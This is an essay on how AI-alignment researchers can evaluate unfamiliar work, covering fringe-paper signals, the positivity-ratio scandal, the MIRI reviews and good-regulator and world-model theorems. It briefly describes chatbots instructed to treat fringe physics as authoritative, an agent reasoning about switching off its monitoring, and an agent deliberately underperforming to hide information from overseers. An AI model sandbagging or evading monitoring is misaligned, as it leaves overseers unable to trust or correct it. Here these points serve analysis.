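A control engineer who joins the team brings referred expertise, meaning expertise gained in one field and applied in another. She can check proofs and adapt them. Collins, Evans and Weinel argue that this works only if she also becomes fluent in her new field, because otherwise she won't know where her old skills apply. She might spend months on an elegant proof about a quantity unrelated to whether a model behaves safely. A recruit who has managed other scientists also knows that people who champion an approach tend to call it simple and ready to use and to say that the alternatives will never work, and she has learned when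 to discount these claims.

A consultant delivers only what the specification asks for, which is why the Cardiff group's software firm was a poor fit for research. Checking a proof is an exception, because the team can give a consultant the definitions, premises and conclusion and ask whether the conclusion follows. She could answer without having thought about language models, and an ambassador could help judge whether the definitions describe a language model.

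A single borrowed theorem may therefore need only an ambassador to work out the question and a consultant to check the proof. A team that expects to use control theory for years would do better to recruit an engineer and give her time to learn how alignment researchers talk. Collins has written that fluency takes months or years, and he had been immersed in the field he studied for nearly a decade when he passed his first test. A team could test its own ambassador's fluency by copying his second test. A control engineer would set eight questions, the ambassador and a few engineers would answer them, and other engineers would mark the answers without knowing who wrote which.

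## Signs and shortcuts used to judge unfamiliar work

No alignment team can get expert help with every unfamiliar paper it receives. Even specialists can't read everything in their own fields, so they sort most papers by signs such as the author's name, the journal and the style. These signs work fairly well for papers by insiders but much less well for papers by outsiders.

### The paper nobody read

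Joe Weber claimed around 1970 to have detected gravitational waves with large metal bars, but by 1996 few physicists still believed him. That year he published a paper reporting that his old signals coincided with bursts of gamma rays. To an outsider, it looked like respectable physics that might win a Nobel Prize. Collins asked people in the gravitational-wave community what they made of the paper and found that he was the only person who had read it.

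Collins calls the skill these physicists were using domain-specific discrimination, which is insiders' non-technical knowledge of which colleagues, journals and claims to take seriously. It depends on knowing the people involved. When LIGO recorded its first gravitational wave in September 2015, Collins saved 104 emails from two days of discussion. They came from 45 people, and he roughly knew 20 of them. He thinks he would have known 40 a few years earlier. He told one physicist that a certain argument seemed very weird, and the physicist agreed but joked that it was less weird considering who had made it. Collins didn't know the person who had made it, so the remark didn't help him much.

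The physicists were very probably right about Weber, whose claims required his bars to be orders of magnitude more sensitive than anyone else thought possible. But they could reasonably ignore the 1996 paper because their field had spent years examining his earlier ones. An alignment researcher who ignores an unknown systems theorist has no such history to rely on.

### Eight reasons for setting a paper aside

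Collins later sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor. The paper argued that the standard detectors, which send laser light through pipes with the air pumped out, could not detect the waves. One recipient praised the text, equations and figures, and said, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." But all the recipients recognised it as fringe work and chose not to study it. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, list eight reasons for this. Collins supplied the first from his knowledge of how scientists train, and the physicists gave the rest.

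| Reason | Does it track quality? | Would it exclude a good outsider? |
|---|---|---|
| Their training directs their attention elsewhere | Only if the field's assumptions are right | Yes |
| The style is subtly wrong | Weakly | Yes |
| They have never heard of the journal | Weakly | Yes |
| They have never heard of the author | Weakly | Yes |
| They have never seen this article or a similar one by the author | Weakly | Yes |
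| The author has achieved little in science | Yes | Only if achievements in other fields don't count |
| The journal and paper keep citing the same few people | Partly | Sometimes, because small fields cite themselves |
| It is a typical attack on relativity, long after physicists stopped taking those seriously | Yes | Not if the argument is new |

Only the last reason concerns what the paper argues. The reason about citations should be applied with care, because Collins and Thorne admit that their own paper cites Collins often, and much alignment research would fail the same test.

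An unfamiliar author's name can help readers judge papers from their own field but not papers from other fields. Suppose 95% of the bad papers physicists receive are by people they have never heard of, compared with only 5% of the good physics papers. An unfamiliar name on a physics paper then multiplies the odds that the paper is bad by 19. But physicists have also never heard of 95% of the engineers and philosophers who write good papers, so an unfamiliar name on a paper from one of those fields isn't evidence of its quality either way.

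The physicists knew they were taking a risk, and one of them mentioned that they might miss "an unknown Einstein". That risk is probably reasonable in a mature field that trains most of the people who will improve it. Alignment research is younger and has more to gain from other disciplines, so it would lose more from the same habits.

Software that judges papers by their vocabulary has a similar weakness. The physics preprint server arXiv uses a program to sort submissions into subjects by their technical words. According to *Automating the Horae* (2016), arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, noticed that the papers the program could not place were often fringe work. Moderators found this useful, but an honest attempt to join two fields might also match neither. In 2015, Collins and his colleagues found that Weber's 1996 paper still passed the screening, presumably because it used the right words.

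### How equations affect readers

Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that his new colleagues were too easily impressed by mathematics. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, paid 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees 50 cents each to rate the quality of two research abstracts from 0 to 100. One was about how foragers share food and the other about how a criminal record affects job applicants. Eriksson added a sentence to one abstract, chosen at random, announcing a mathematical model of "sequential effects":

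*TPP* = *T*₀ − *fT*₀*d*<sub>*f*</sub>² − *fT*<sub>*P*</sub>*d*<sub>*f*</sub>

The equation came from a study of reaction times and meant nothing in either abstract. On average, participants rated whichever abstract contained it 4.7 points higher. The difference was 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences and 13.9 among those with degrees in other fields, such as education. People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated the abstract with the equation 1.3 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Having read more than a hundred research reports did not reduce the effect.

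The effect is modest, less than a quarter of the standard deviation of 21 points, and only 12% of the participants had doctorates. Eriksson also didn't test whether mathematical training protected the scientists. He mentions a similar experiment from 2008, in which irrelevant neuroscience made psychological explanations more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists. That suggests people need to know the particular subject to avoid being impressed by irrelevant material. A machine-learning researcher would notice undefined symbols in a line of algebra, but a page of category theory might impress her as easily as it would a sociologist.

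Equations can also put readers off. Fawcett and Higginson (2012), in *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, counted the equations in all 649 papers that three leading journals of ecology and evolution published in 1998, and the citations those papers had received by May 2011. Each additional equation per page of the main text was associated with 28% fewer citations. The drop came from non-theoretical papers, which cited the work 35% less for each additional equation per page. Citations from theoretical papers showed no such drop.

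This was not an experiment, and papers full of equations may simply have narrower subjects. Fawcett and Higginson also found no effect from equations in an appendix, and they suggest moving some of the mathematics there. But the margin of error runs from 35% fewer citations to 52% more, so equations in an appendix could be as off-putting as those in the main text. They also suggest explaining in words, between the equations, what each assumption means. This would help an outsider more, because she could then judge whether the assumptions fit her own problem. They warn that an appendix can hide those assumptions.

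The two studies suggest that equations impress people who only have to rate a paper but discourage people who might have used it. An author from another field can therefore win an alignment researcher's respect without getting her to check the work.

### Close and distant reviewers

If outsiders are easily impressed, a funder might prefer the available specialist whose work is closest to the proposal. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues redesigned a medical school's grant competition to test how much a reviewer's closeness to the topic matters. They recruited 142 researchers, only some of whom worked on the endocrine disease that the proposals addressed. Each reviewer scored 15 short proposals, randomly assigned from a pool of 150, on a scale from 1 to 10, for a total of 2,130 scores. Reviewers didn't know who had written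 a proposal or who else was judging it.

Boudreau and colleagues measured the distance between an evaluator and a proposal by comparing the proposal's standard medical keywords with those for the evaluator's own publications. The most distant evaluators scored proposals about one point higher than the closest ones did. Evaluators were assigned at random, so the proposals can't explain the difference. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more faults, and they estimate that relying on the closest experts would have moved the average proposal by more than 30 places in the ranking.

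Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. On a straight-line estimate, the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel. Most of the drop occurred among the most novel fifth of proposals, and a little novelty raised scores. This result is less certain, because nobody can assign novelty at random and the estimate uses only 689 of the scores. They also can't rule out that very novel proposals really are worse.

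A paper that applies control theory to language models would count as novel by this measure because few people have put those words together. An alignment researcher who knows no control theory would probably miss its technical faults but still mark it down for being strange. Because the missed faults raise the score while the strangeness lowers it, the paper gets a middling score whether or not it is sound.

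### The positivity ratio

In 2005, the psychologists Barbara Fredrickson and Marcial Losada wrote in *American Psychologist* that people flourish if they have between 2.9013 and 11.6346 positive emotions for every negative one. They said the lower threshold was the same for individuals, couples and groups of any size. Other scholars had cited the article 322 times by April 2013, according to the Web of Knowledge. Discover's *"Positivity Ratio" Criticized In New Sokal Affair* puts the figure at 964. Fredrickson had also written a popular book, with a paperback subtitle that included the phrase "3-to-1 Ratio That Will Change Your Life".

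The number came from three papers, and Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2013), in *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking*, went through them in order. In the first, Losada described watching 60 business teams of eight people through one-way mirrors and coding what they said. He counted the significant correlations between team members' behaviour, which he called "nexi". The best teams averaged 32, the middling ones 22 and the worst 18. He then modelled the meetings with three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz had published in 1963 as a simplified description of a heated fluid:

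d*X*/d*t* = *σ*(*Y* − *X*)  
d*Y*/d*t* = *rX* − *Y* − *XZ*  
d*Z*/d*t* = *XY* − *bZ*

In a fluid, *X*, *Y* and *Z* describe motion and temperature differences, while *σ*, *r* and *b* are fixed properties of the fluid and its flow. Losada relabelled *X* as the balance between inquiry and advocacy, *Y* as attention to others or oneself, and *Z* as "emotional space". He set *r* equal to the number of nexi.

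The second paper, by Losada and Heaphy, converted nexi into a ratio of positive to negative remarks:

*P*/*N* = (*r* − 16 − 1)/*b*

Losada had started his simulations at 16, and *b* was 8/3. The formula gave 5.625, 1.875 and 0.375 for the three kinds of team, very close to the measured 5.614, 1.855 and 0.363. The match is less impressive than it looks, because the formula had an adjustable offset and scale and only three numbers to fit.

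In the third paper, Fredrickson and Losada identified flourishing with chaos in the mathematical sense. The fluid's steady flow becomes unstable, and its motion chaotic, when *r* passes

*σ*(*σ* + *b* + 3)/(*σ* − *b* − 1),

which is about 24.7368 if *σ* is 10. Substituting that into the formula gives (24.7368 − 17) × 3/8 = 2.9013. They obtained the upper limit from a value of *r* near 48, where they believed that chaos ended. In fact it continues, with interruptions, until *r* is at least about 200.

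Brown and colleagues found problems at nearly every stage of Losada's argument. A model of this kind needs variables that change smoothly over time, without outside influence or chance, and at rates that depend only on the present, not the past. Losada didn't try to show that his variables met any of these conditions, and he never presented data that changed smoothly over time. He also needed to justify his particular equations and constants, but for the equations he offered little more than a play on words. Lorenz's *r* is related to buoyancy and viscosity, and Losada had noticed that good teams worked in a "buoyant" atmosphere while bad ones seemed stuck in a "viscous" one.

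The easiest way to catch the error was to ask where each number in the final formula came from and then try changing that number. The 16 was a starting value, which doesn't affect the chaotic system's long-run behavior. The 10 was a convenient choice that another meteorologist had made in 1962 to illustrate his equations. If he had chosen 16 instead of 10, the fluid would have behaved in much the same way, but the threshold for human happiness would have been 4.17. A psychologist with a calculator could have discovered this in a few minutes without knowing anything about fluids.

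Checking only whether each line followed from the previous one would not have exposed the problem. Brown and colleagues call the last step of the second paper "perfectly correct algebra" if one accepts what came before, and a proof-checking program would have accepted it too. Most of the eight signs would also have missed the problem, since the journal was prominent and Fredrickson was well known.

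Readers could not have found the problem in the article's own data either. Flourishing students had an average ratio of 3.2 and the others 2.3, on either side of the supposed threshold of 2.9. But Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2014) point out in *The Persistence of Wishful Thinking* that two averages fit a steady rise as well as a sudden jump. They estimate from the published statistics that about 36% of the students who were not flourishing had ratios above 2.9.

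Nick Brown was a part-time student when he noticed the problem with Losada's equations, according to Mind Hacks' *The death of the chaotic positivity ratio* (2013), and he recruited the psychologist Harris Friedman and the physicist Alan Sokal to help. Three researchers had already written in 2008 that the reasoning behind the equations was unclear, and Andrés Navas had published a similar but shorter critique in 2011, but people kept citing the work. Fredrickson and Losada withdrew the model in 2013, though Fredrickson continued to argue that a tipping point might exist. Brown and his colleagues never disputed that more positive emotion usually goes with better outcomes.

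### The 2016 reviews of agent foundations

In 2016, Open Philanthropy had to judge unfamiliar mathematics when it considered a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had started much of the work in agent foundations. Open Philanthropy found this work "especially difficult to evaluate" and commissioned reviews of five papers and results that MIRI considered among its best. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, says that four of the funder's technical advisers and eight outsiders (seven computer science professors and a graduate student) took part (Soares 2016, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*).

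MIRI (2016) acknowledged that the reviews were generally negative. Reviewers thought two of the papers were unimportant and their directions of research were unlikely to be productive. One paper covered assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, and the other covered learning to make predictions in settings where feedback may arrive after a very long delay. Open Philanthropy's advisers were sceptical or uncertain about whether the work had much to do with aligning AI systems with human values.

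These are two separate criticisms, because a theorem could be minor in one field and useful in the other. A professor can judge whether a theorem about prediction matters to computer science without having considered its possible use in alignment. MIRI had put these papers forward as some of its best, so it clearly disagreed about their importance. Soares published his reply together with comments on MIRI's research methods that his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had written before the reviews came in, so readers could compare the purpose of the research with the reviewers' opinions of it.

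MIRI and its critics also disagreed about what the reviews had tested. In *Is the logical induction result going to be published/presented at a conference?*, a MIRI employee said that Open Philanthropy left out the only paper MIRI had sent that was written with academic publication in mind. Another participant replied that the reviews were more damaging than MIRI was suggesting. The employee has a point about presentation, but at least one of the reviewed papers had appeared at an academic conference on theorem proving. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains only one external review of that paper. In Boudreau and colleagues' study, about 14 evaluators scored each proposal, and differences between proposals still accounted for only 26% of the variation in scores.

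Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations". It later renewed the grant at $3.75 million over three years, and recalled that in 2016 it had been unconvinced by MIRI's approach and had struggled to evaluate the technical quality of the research, even with twelve reviewers.

### Can language models judge?

Collins and Thorne doubt that a language model is a good judge of unfamiliar work, even though it has read more mathematics, cybernetics and philosophy than any reviewer and is available at once. They argue that scientists work out new ideas mostly by talking in small groups, and that the results reach the written record late, if at all. Models learn from the written record. For example, someone building an early type of gas laser from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser wouldn't work. People who had talked to a successful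 group mounted the capacitor upside down above the electrode, which kept the connecting wire short. They didn't write down why the length mattered until later.

Collins and Thorne think that most reasons for ignoring a fringe paper are of this kind. A model might pick up some of them from patterns in text, such as which journals mainstream physicists never cite. But a reader who relied on such patterns would reject every radically new idea, since it has no support in the literature yet. Collins and Thorne also argue that models seem to get cleverer mainly because people write down more answers or because developers correct the models by hand. ChatGPT failed a trick version of a well-known probability puzzle in 2023, and models solved it about a year later, after people had discussed it online.

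That explanation doesn't cover everything AI systems can do. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof combines a language model with a search for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It trained by attempting millions of problems and learning from the proofs that passed. The Olympiad problems were new, so it can't have copied the answers from human writing.

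Results like this don't refute their point about judgement, because a computer could confirm that the proofs were valid and the organisers had already chosen the questions. Someone deciding whether a cybernetics theorem is useful for understanding language models has neither advantage. Collins and Thorne expect machines to do well in what they call hypernormal science, where specialists agree so completely on methods that progress means solving set puzzles.

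Researchers have begun to test models' judgement directly. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) uses 300 papers from six disciplines, with 5,700 more in reserve, and rates each paper with a seven-part index built from publication databases that include citation counts. If citations weigh heavily in the index, a model could score well by predicting which work becomes popular, and the positivity ratio was very popular despite its flaws. Asking a model about the positivity ratio would also be a poor test, because the model may have read Brown and colleagues' critique, which has been online since 2013. A better test would use new papers in which someone has hidden a known error.

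In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) gave several models a false report that LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10 solar masses, and asked them to write it up for a physics journal. Only one or two objected that a neutron star can't exceed about 2.5 solar masses, and none noticed that LIGO couldn't detect such a system. Missing these errors is a bad sign in a reviewer, though the models might have done better if asked to find mistakes.

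In their main demonstration, they built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, one for gravitational waves and one for the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. Each received ten papers from viXra, a server for unorthodox physics whose name is "arXiv" backwards. They did not retrain the model. They told each chatbot to treat its papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream physics, and not to give references that led back to viXra. Two physicists then marked the answers out of ten:

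| Subject | Questions | Unmodified GPT-5.1 | Chatbot with fringe papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-structure constant | 5 | 6–10 | mostly 0–1 |
| Gravitational waves | 6 | 6–10 | 0–2 |

The unmodified model answered that no accepted formula produces the fine-structure constant, while the altered model gave several formulas. The three team members who were not physicists could not have told which answers were wrong.

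The experiment by Collins and colleagues supports their conclusion that people can easily make models misleading. It is weak evidence that models can't recognise fringe work, because the researchers instructed the models not to try. The unmodified GPT-5.1 did rather well, and stronger models have appeared since. To test whether a model can tell fringe work from mainstream work, a researcher could remove the names from one paper of each kind on the same subject and ask the model which deserves a specialist's time, and why.

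### Theories written with chatbots

A person working alone can create much the same conditions by accident. She uploads her notes on a new theory of alignment and asks a chatbot to develop them. The chatbot starts from her notes and tends to agree with her, and after a few weeks she has forty pages of definitions, theorems and references. Alignment forums began to receive many texts like this in 2025, and LessWrong adopted a policy on AI-written posts in March of that year.

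Chatbots have made a professional style much less informative. Eriksson's participants were impressed by one meaningless equation, and a chatbot can write many that refer to each other. Suppose 10% of papers from unknown outsiders are good, and that before chatbots 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones looked professional. A professional-looking paper then had a 47% chance of being good. If 95% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones now look professional, the chance falls to about 10%, and a reader learns almost nothing from the style.

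Readers may rely more on names and institutions because these are harder to fake than other signs of quality. That would save time, but it would also exclude good outsiders. It is fairer to ask the author a few questions, such as where a constant comes from, what would happen if it were different, and what observation would prove the theory wrong. An author who understands her theory can usually answer these in a short conversation without a chatbot's help. A reader can also give the text to a new model, without saying who wrote it or what to think of it, ask for the first step that doesn't follow, and then check that step herself. Even if the model finds none, she still has to decide whether the definitions describe any real AI system.

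## Systems theory: what the good regulator theorem proves

The good regulator theorem shows why a reader has to check a theorem's definitions as well as its proof. The proof is about half a page long and essentially sound, but for fifty years people have drawn a conclusion from the theorem that doesn't follow.

Conant and Ashby wanted to know whether the designer of a control system has to start by building a model. Someone planning air traffic control might first model the flow of planes around the airport, but a colleague could object that there was a quicker way. Conant and Ashby claimed to have proved that there wasn't, because every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. They also hoped to found a "theoretical neurology". The brain regulates its owner's survival, so by their theorem it would have to model its surroundings.

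Alignment researchers similarly ask whether an AI agent that can keep a company's accounts for a year contains a model of the company or has picked up thousands of habits that happen to work. An agent with a model could work out what would happen in situations it has never met, including if it switched off its monitoring. Researchers could also look for the model and inspect it. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) add in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that machine-learning systems often fail in unfamiliar conditions. If good performance implied an accurate model, people might know better when to trust these systems.

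### The proof

The theorem uses three variables. *S* is the state of the system, such as the weather outside a house, which varies at random with fixed probabilities. *R* is what the regulator does, such as running the heating. *Z* is the outcome, such as the temperature indoors, and *R* and *S* determine it completely through the function *Z* = *ψ*(*R*, *S*). The probabilities *p*(*R* | *S*) describe a regulator by giving the chance of each action in each state.

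Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They measure unpredictability by entropy:

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*)

This is zero bits if the outcome is always the same and one bit if two outcomes are equally likely.

They first prove a lemma: in any given state, a regulator with the lowest possible entropy never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes. Suppose it did. In some state it sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome *a* and sometimes one that leads to outcome *b*, and *a* is at least as likely as *b* overall. Now let it take the first action slightly more often and the second slightly less, so that a small probability *δ* moves from *b* to *a*. The entropy changes at the rate

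log₂ [(*p*<sub>*b*</sub> − *δ*)/(*p*<sub>*a*</sub> + *δ*)],

which is negative because the top is smaller than the bottom. The entropy falls, so it wasn't the lowest possible after all.

Harwood's guide to the theorem has an example with three equally likely states. In two of them the regulator always brings about outcome *z*₁. In the other it tosses a coin between an action that leads to *z*₁ and an action that leads to *z*₃. Overall, *z*₁ has probability 5/6 and *z*₃ has probability 1/6, so the entropy is

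(5/6) log₂(6/5) + (1/6) log₂ 6 ≈ 0.65 bits.

If the regulator stops tossing the coin and always takes the first action, *z*₁ is certain and the entropy is zero.

The lemma still allows one kind of randomness. When two actions lead to the same outcome, the regulator can choose between them at random without raising the entropy. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator unnecessarily complex. Without the random choice, it takes exactly one action in each state, so *R* = *h*(*S*) for some function *h*. The whole theorem is that if you know the state of the system, you can tell what the simplest of the best regulators will do.

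### From a function to a model

Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model because its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping". But a mapping can give the same value for every input. Suppose a house is so well insulated that it stays at 20°C in any weather as long as the windows are shut. A regulator that always keeps them shut produces zero entropy and uses no randomness, so it satisfies the theorem. By Conant and Ashby's definition it is a model of the weather, but nobody could learn anything about the weather by watching the regulator.

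The setup is also narrower than Conant and Ashby's example suggests. They illustrate regulation with a hunter who shoots at a passing pheasant and has to allow for the wind and the angle of flight. But their proof uses *p*(*R* | *S*), so the regulator sees the state of the system directly and perfectly. Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that this is a different problem from the one they described, and that they don't mention the change. Their measure of success, entropy, also ignores which outcome occurs, so a heating system that held a bedroom at 60°C all year would get the best possible score, zero.

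Conant and Ashby knew that their definition of "model" was a weak point. They start with a tabletop replica of Chartres cathedral, which everyone would call a model. A relief model of Switzerland may exaggerate the height of the mountains, and a subway map keeps only the connections between stations. Each example is less like the replica than the last, and they found no natural place to stop. They admitted that one could make almost any claim true, including their own title, "simply by adjusting the definitions", but they still thought their definition was worth a theorem. A reader who reached that page would know what the title meant, but the abstract doesn't include this warning.

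Many people have repeated the title without the warning. According to *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, a philosophy paper, cognitive scientists have cited the theorem as if it proved mathematically that the best way of acting requires an internal model. In November 2026, *From Maps to Metabolism* rejected an argument that used the theorem to show that machines are conscious, but granted "entirely" that regulation requires internal models.

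The mathematician John Baez argued in a 2016 blog post that it was unclear whether the paper proved what it set out to. A reply, *Homunculomorphisms • 2* (2016), separated the question of whether a regulator has knowledge of the system from the question of whether that knowledge takes the form of a model. Asking an engineer may not help much with either question. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* describes asking a friend and a teacher at the University of Illinois, where Ashby had worked, about the internal model principle, a related result in control theory that neither recognised.

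### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth looked for conditions under which a regulator really would have to build a model. Imagine a nurse who examines a patient on arrival and writes a note. Hours later a doctor asks a question, and the nurse has to answer it from the note alone. *X* is what the nurse observed, *S* is the patient's true condition, *M* is the note and *Y* is the doctor's question. Wentworth's theorem has four conditions:

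1. The regulator makes the best possible decisions, judged by expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities.
2. Information arrives in at least two stages, and the regulator has to remember the first stage until it acts.
3. Memory is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as it can without making worse decisions.
4. The later information can pose many different problems. Whenever two early observations imply different probabilities for the state of the system, at least one of these problems has a different best answer in the two cases.

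If two sets of symptoms imply the same probabilities for every possible illness, the best answer to any question is the same for both, so the nurse saves space by writing the same note. If they imply different probabilities, the doctor might ask a question whose best answer differs between them, so the notes must differ. The notes therefore correspond exactly to the probabilities *P*(*S* | *X*), however the nurse writes them down.

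Most people would call such a note a model of the patient's condition, and a note that never changed would not be good enough. But the theorem covers only regulators that are optimal and as economical as possible, whereas a large neural network makes mistakes and has room for information it doesn't need. Shai and colleagues found experimentally that small transformers encode the probabilities of hidden states, but nobody has shown that those networks meet Wentworth's conditions.

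Readers can easily overlook these conditions too. One LessWrong reader took the post to show that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use models of their surroundings. The reader called it a fairly rigorous argument for something many people doubt, but admitted to not having the mathematical skill to evaluate it.

### Two other meanings of "model"

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) cite both blog posts but solve the problem by changing what "model" means. They consider any device with internal states that senses and acts on its surroundings. They call it a good regulator if there is some set of acceptable situations that the device and its surroundings never leave once they are in it. They prove that an observer can always attribute beliefs to a good regulator, and that these beliefs change consistently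 as it senses and acts.

A simple heater shows how this works. The room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The heater switches off at 21°C and on at 19°C. In normal running, an observer can therefore say that the heater "believes" the room is at 19 or 20 degrees when it is on, and at 20 or 21 when it is off. After a minute of heating, a room that was at 19 or 20 degrees must be at 20 or 21. The heater then switches off if the sensor registers 21 and stays on otherwise, and the attributed belief is correct in both cases.

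This theorem covers every good regulator, including the complicated ones that Conant and Ashby's proof leaves out. But the observer partly chooses which beliefs to attribute to a regulator, and another observer might choose different ones. The beliefs can also be trivial. A doorstop holds a door open, so an observer can attribute to it the unchanging belief that the door is open. Virgo and colleagues contrast this with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They don't yet have a measure of where a system falls between the two, which is what an alignment researcher would most want to know.

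Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, defines a model in terms of description length. *K*(*W*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the world *W*. The regulator *R* contains a model of the world if knowing *R* makes that program shorter, and the saving is

*M* = *K*(*W*) + *K*(*R*) − *K*(*W*, *R*).

A good regulator makes the world's output Δ bits simpler than it would be with the regulator off. Ruffini proves that, given the output, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator is at most a constant times 2<sup>*M*</sup> × 2<sup>−Δ</sup>, where *M* is the number of bits of information the two share. He concludes that when Δ is large, the regulator very probably shares a lot of information with the world.

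A mute button casts doubt on that conclusion. Holding it down turns an hour of complicated sound into silence, so Δ is very large, but a regulator that only holds down a button shares almost no information with the broadcast. The bound does not make such a regulator improbable compared with the alternatives, because a pair of world and regulator is more probable when the regulator adds few bits to the description of the world. A complicated regulator can add few bits by sharing information with the world, but a very simple one adds few even if it shares none.

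### Do capable agents contain world models?

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied agents that can pursue many different goals. They defined a world model as something that gives, for every state and action, the approximate probability of each possible next state. They proved that anyone who can watch a sufficiently capable agent choose between goals can work out these probabilities.

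Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a cup 70% of the time. An observer asks the robot to choose between two goals for its next ten attempts: at most *r* successes, or more than *r*. The robot has to commit to one with its first action. When *r* is small, it should choose "more than *r*". The chance of at most six successes is 35% and the chance of at most seven is 62%, so a robot that chooses perfectly switches to "at most *r*" when *r* reaches seven. From that switch alone, the observer can estimate the gripper's success rate as 7.5/11, or 68%. With a hundred attempts, the estimate would be 69.8%.

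Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent's chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible. If this holds for all goals with up to *n* stages, the error in estimating a probability *P* is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

For *P* = 0.7, *δ* = 0.1 and *n* = 101, this is about 0.07.

They also proved that an agent with only one-step goals need not contain such a model. The agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, traces the problem with the good regulator theorem to this point. A constant response, like the shut windows, can be enough for immediate control, but it fails when an agent has to coordinate several steps.

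The result is much closer to what alignment researchers wanted, but "contain" still suggests more than the proof establishes. The proof shows that the agent's policy, its complete pattern of choices, carries the information, but not that the agent uses this information to plan, or where in the network to find it. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and every history would also satisfy the theorem. The conference proceedings list the paper as *General agents need world models*, which could suggest even more strongly that the agent consults one.

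Richens and colleagues hope that people could extract world models from capable agents and use them to check whether plans are safe. The extraction depends on the agent trying to achieve every goal it is given. If an agent deliberately did badly on some goals, the extracted model could be wrong about the things the agent was trying to hide.

### Replies and extensions

Small errors compound over a long task. An agent that does 99% as well as possible at each stage has less than 1% of a perfect agent's chance of getting through 500 stages. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for agents that choose an action from the current state and goal alone. If such an agent is imperfect, then for any failure rate below 100%, it fails more often than that on some sufficiently long goal. So no imperfect agent of this kind can meet Richens and colleagues' assumption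 for goals of every length.

Lu and colleagues therefore test one step at a time, because a long task often depends on a single step, such as logging in to a website. They prove a tighter limit on the error, about 0.03 for the numbers used above, for an agent that does well on goals designed around that step. But the algorithm in their paper takes the true probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices agree with it. It could show whether an agent understands a step that people already understand, but it could not teach people anything new about the world.

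In practice, failing at one goal may not matter much. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Although every agent failed completely on some goals, the average error of the extracted model still shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. Nayebi has since proved a version of the result that requires only good average performance and allows agents to act partly at random.

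Most real agents also can't see the whole state of their environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to such agents. Nayebi argues that good performance does not generally reveal the underlying probabilities in this setting, because different hidden processes can look the same to the agent. Nayebi attributes the apparent conflict to Cifuentes's assumption that the goals themselves are fully observed. Without that assumption, Nayebi proves the weaker result that the agent's memory has to distinguish between histories that call for different predictions, provided that its tasks test the difference.

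Harwood and colleagues consider an agent with a single goal. If there are *n* states and *m* actions, there are *m*<sup>*n*</sup> policies that choose one action for each state. By symmetry, each policy is the best one in an equal share of all possible environments. Learning which policy is best therefore gives an observer log₂(*m*<sup>*n*</sup>) = *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about the environment. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment needs 1,900 separate probabilities. So an agent could be perfect at one task and reveal very little about the world. The observer also has to know that the policy is the best one, so some of this information comes from outside the agent.

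### What has to come with the mathematics

Scientists apply some pieces of mathematics, such as the diffusion equation, to many subjects. The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys calls these "computational templates". A template rests on assumptions made in building it, and each new user has to check them again. Losada didn't check them when he applied Lorenz's equations for a heated fluid to business meetings.

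Tarja Knuuttila and Andrea Loettgers add that a formalism usually moves between fields with an idea about what it describes. Physicists used the Ising model for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours. Other researchers adapted it to neural networks and to opinions in a crowd because they also took over the idea that many simple parts can produce a large pattern by influencing each other. Justin Price, who studied borrowing in chemistry, looks at the "landing zone", the concepts and problems the receiving field already has.

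The good regulator theorem's idea of having a model was hard to carry over into machine learning, where "model" already meant a trained network. The term "world model" is not much clearer. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and lists uses that range from learned simulators to systems that generate video.

We can see what each theorem means by "model" by asking whether a regulator that always does the same thing would have one.

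| Work | What counts as a model | Would a regulator that always does the same thing count? |
|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | The action is a function of the system's state | Yes |
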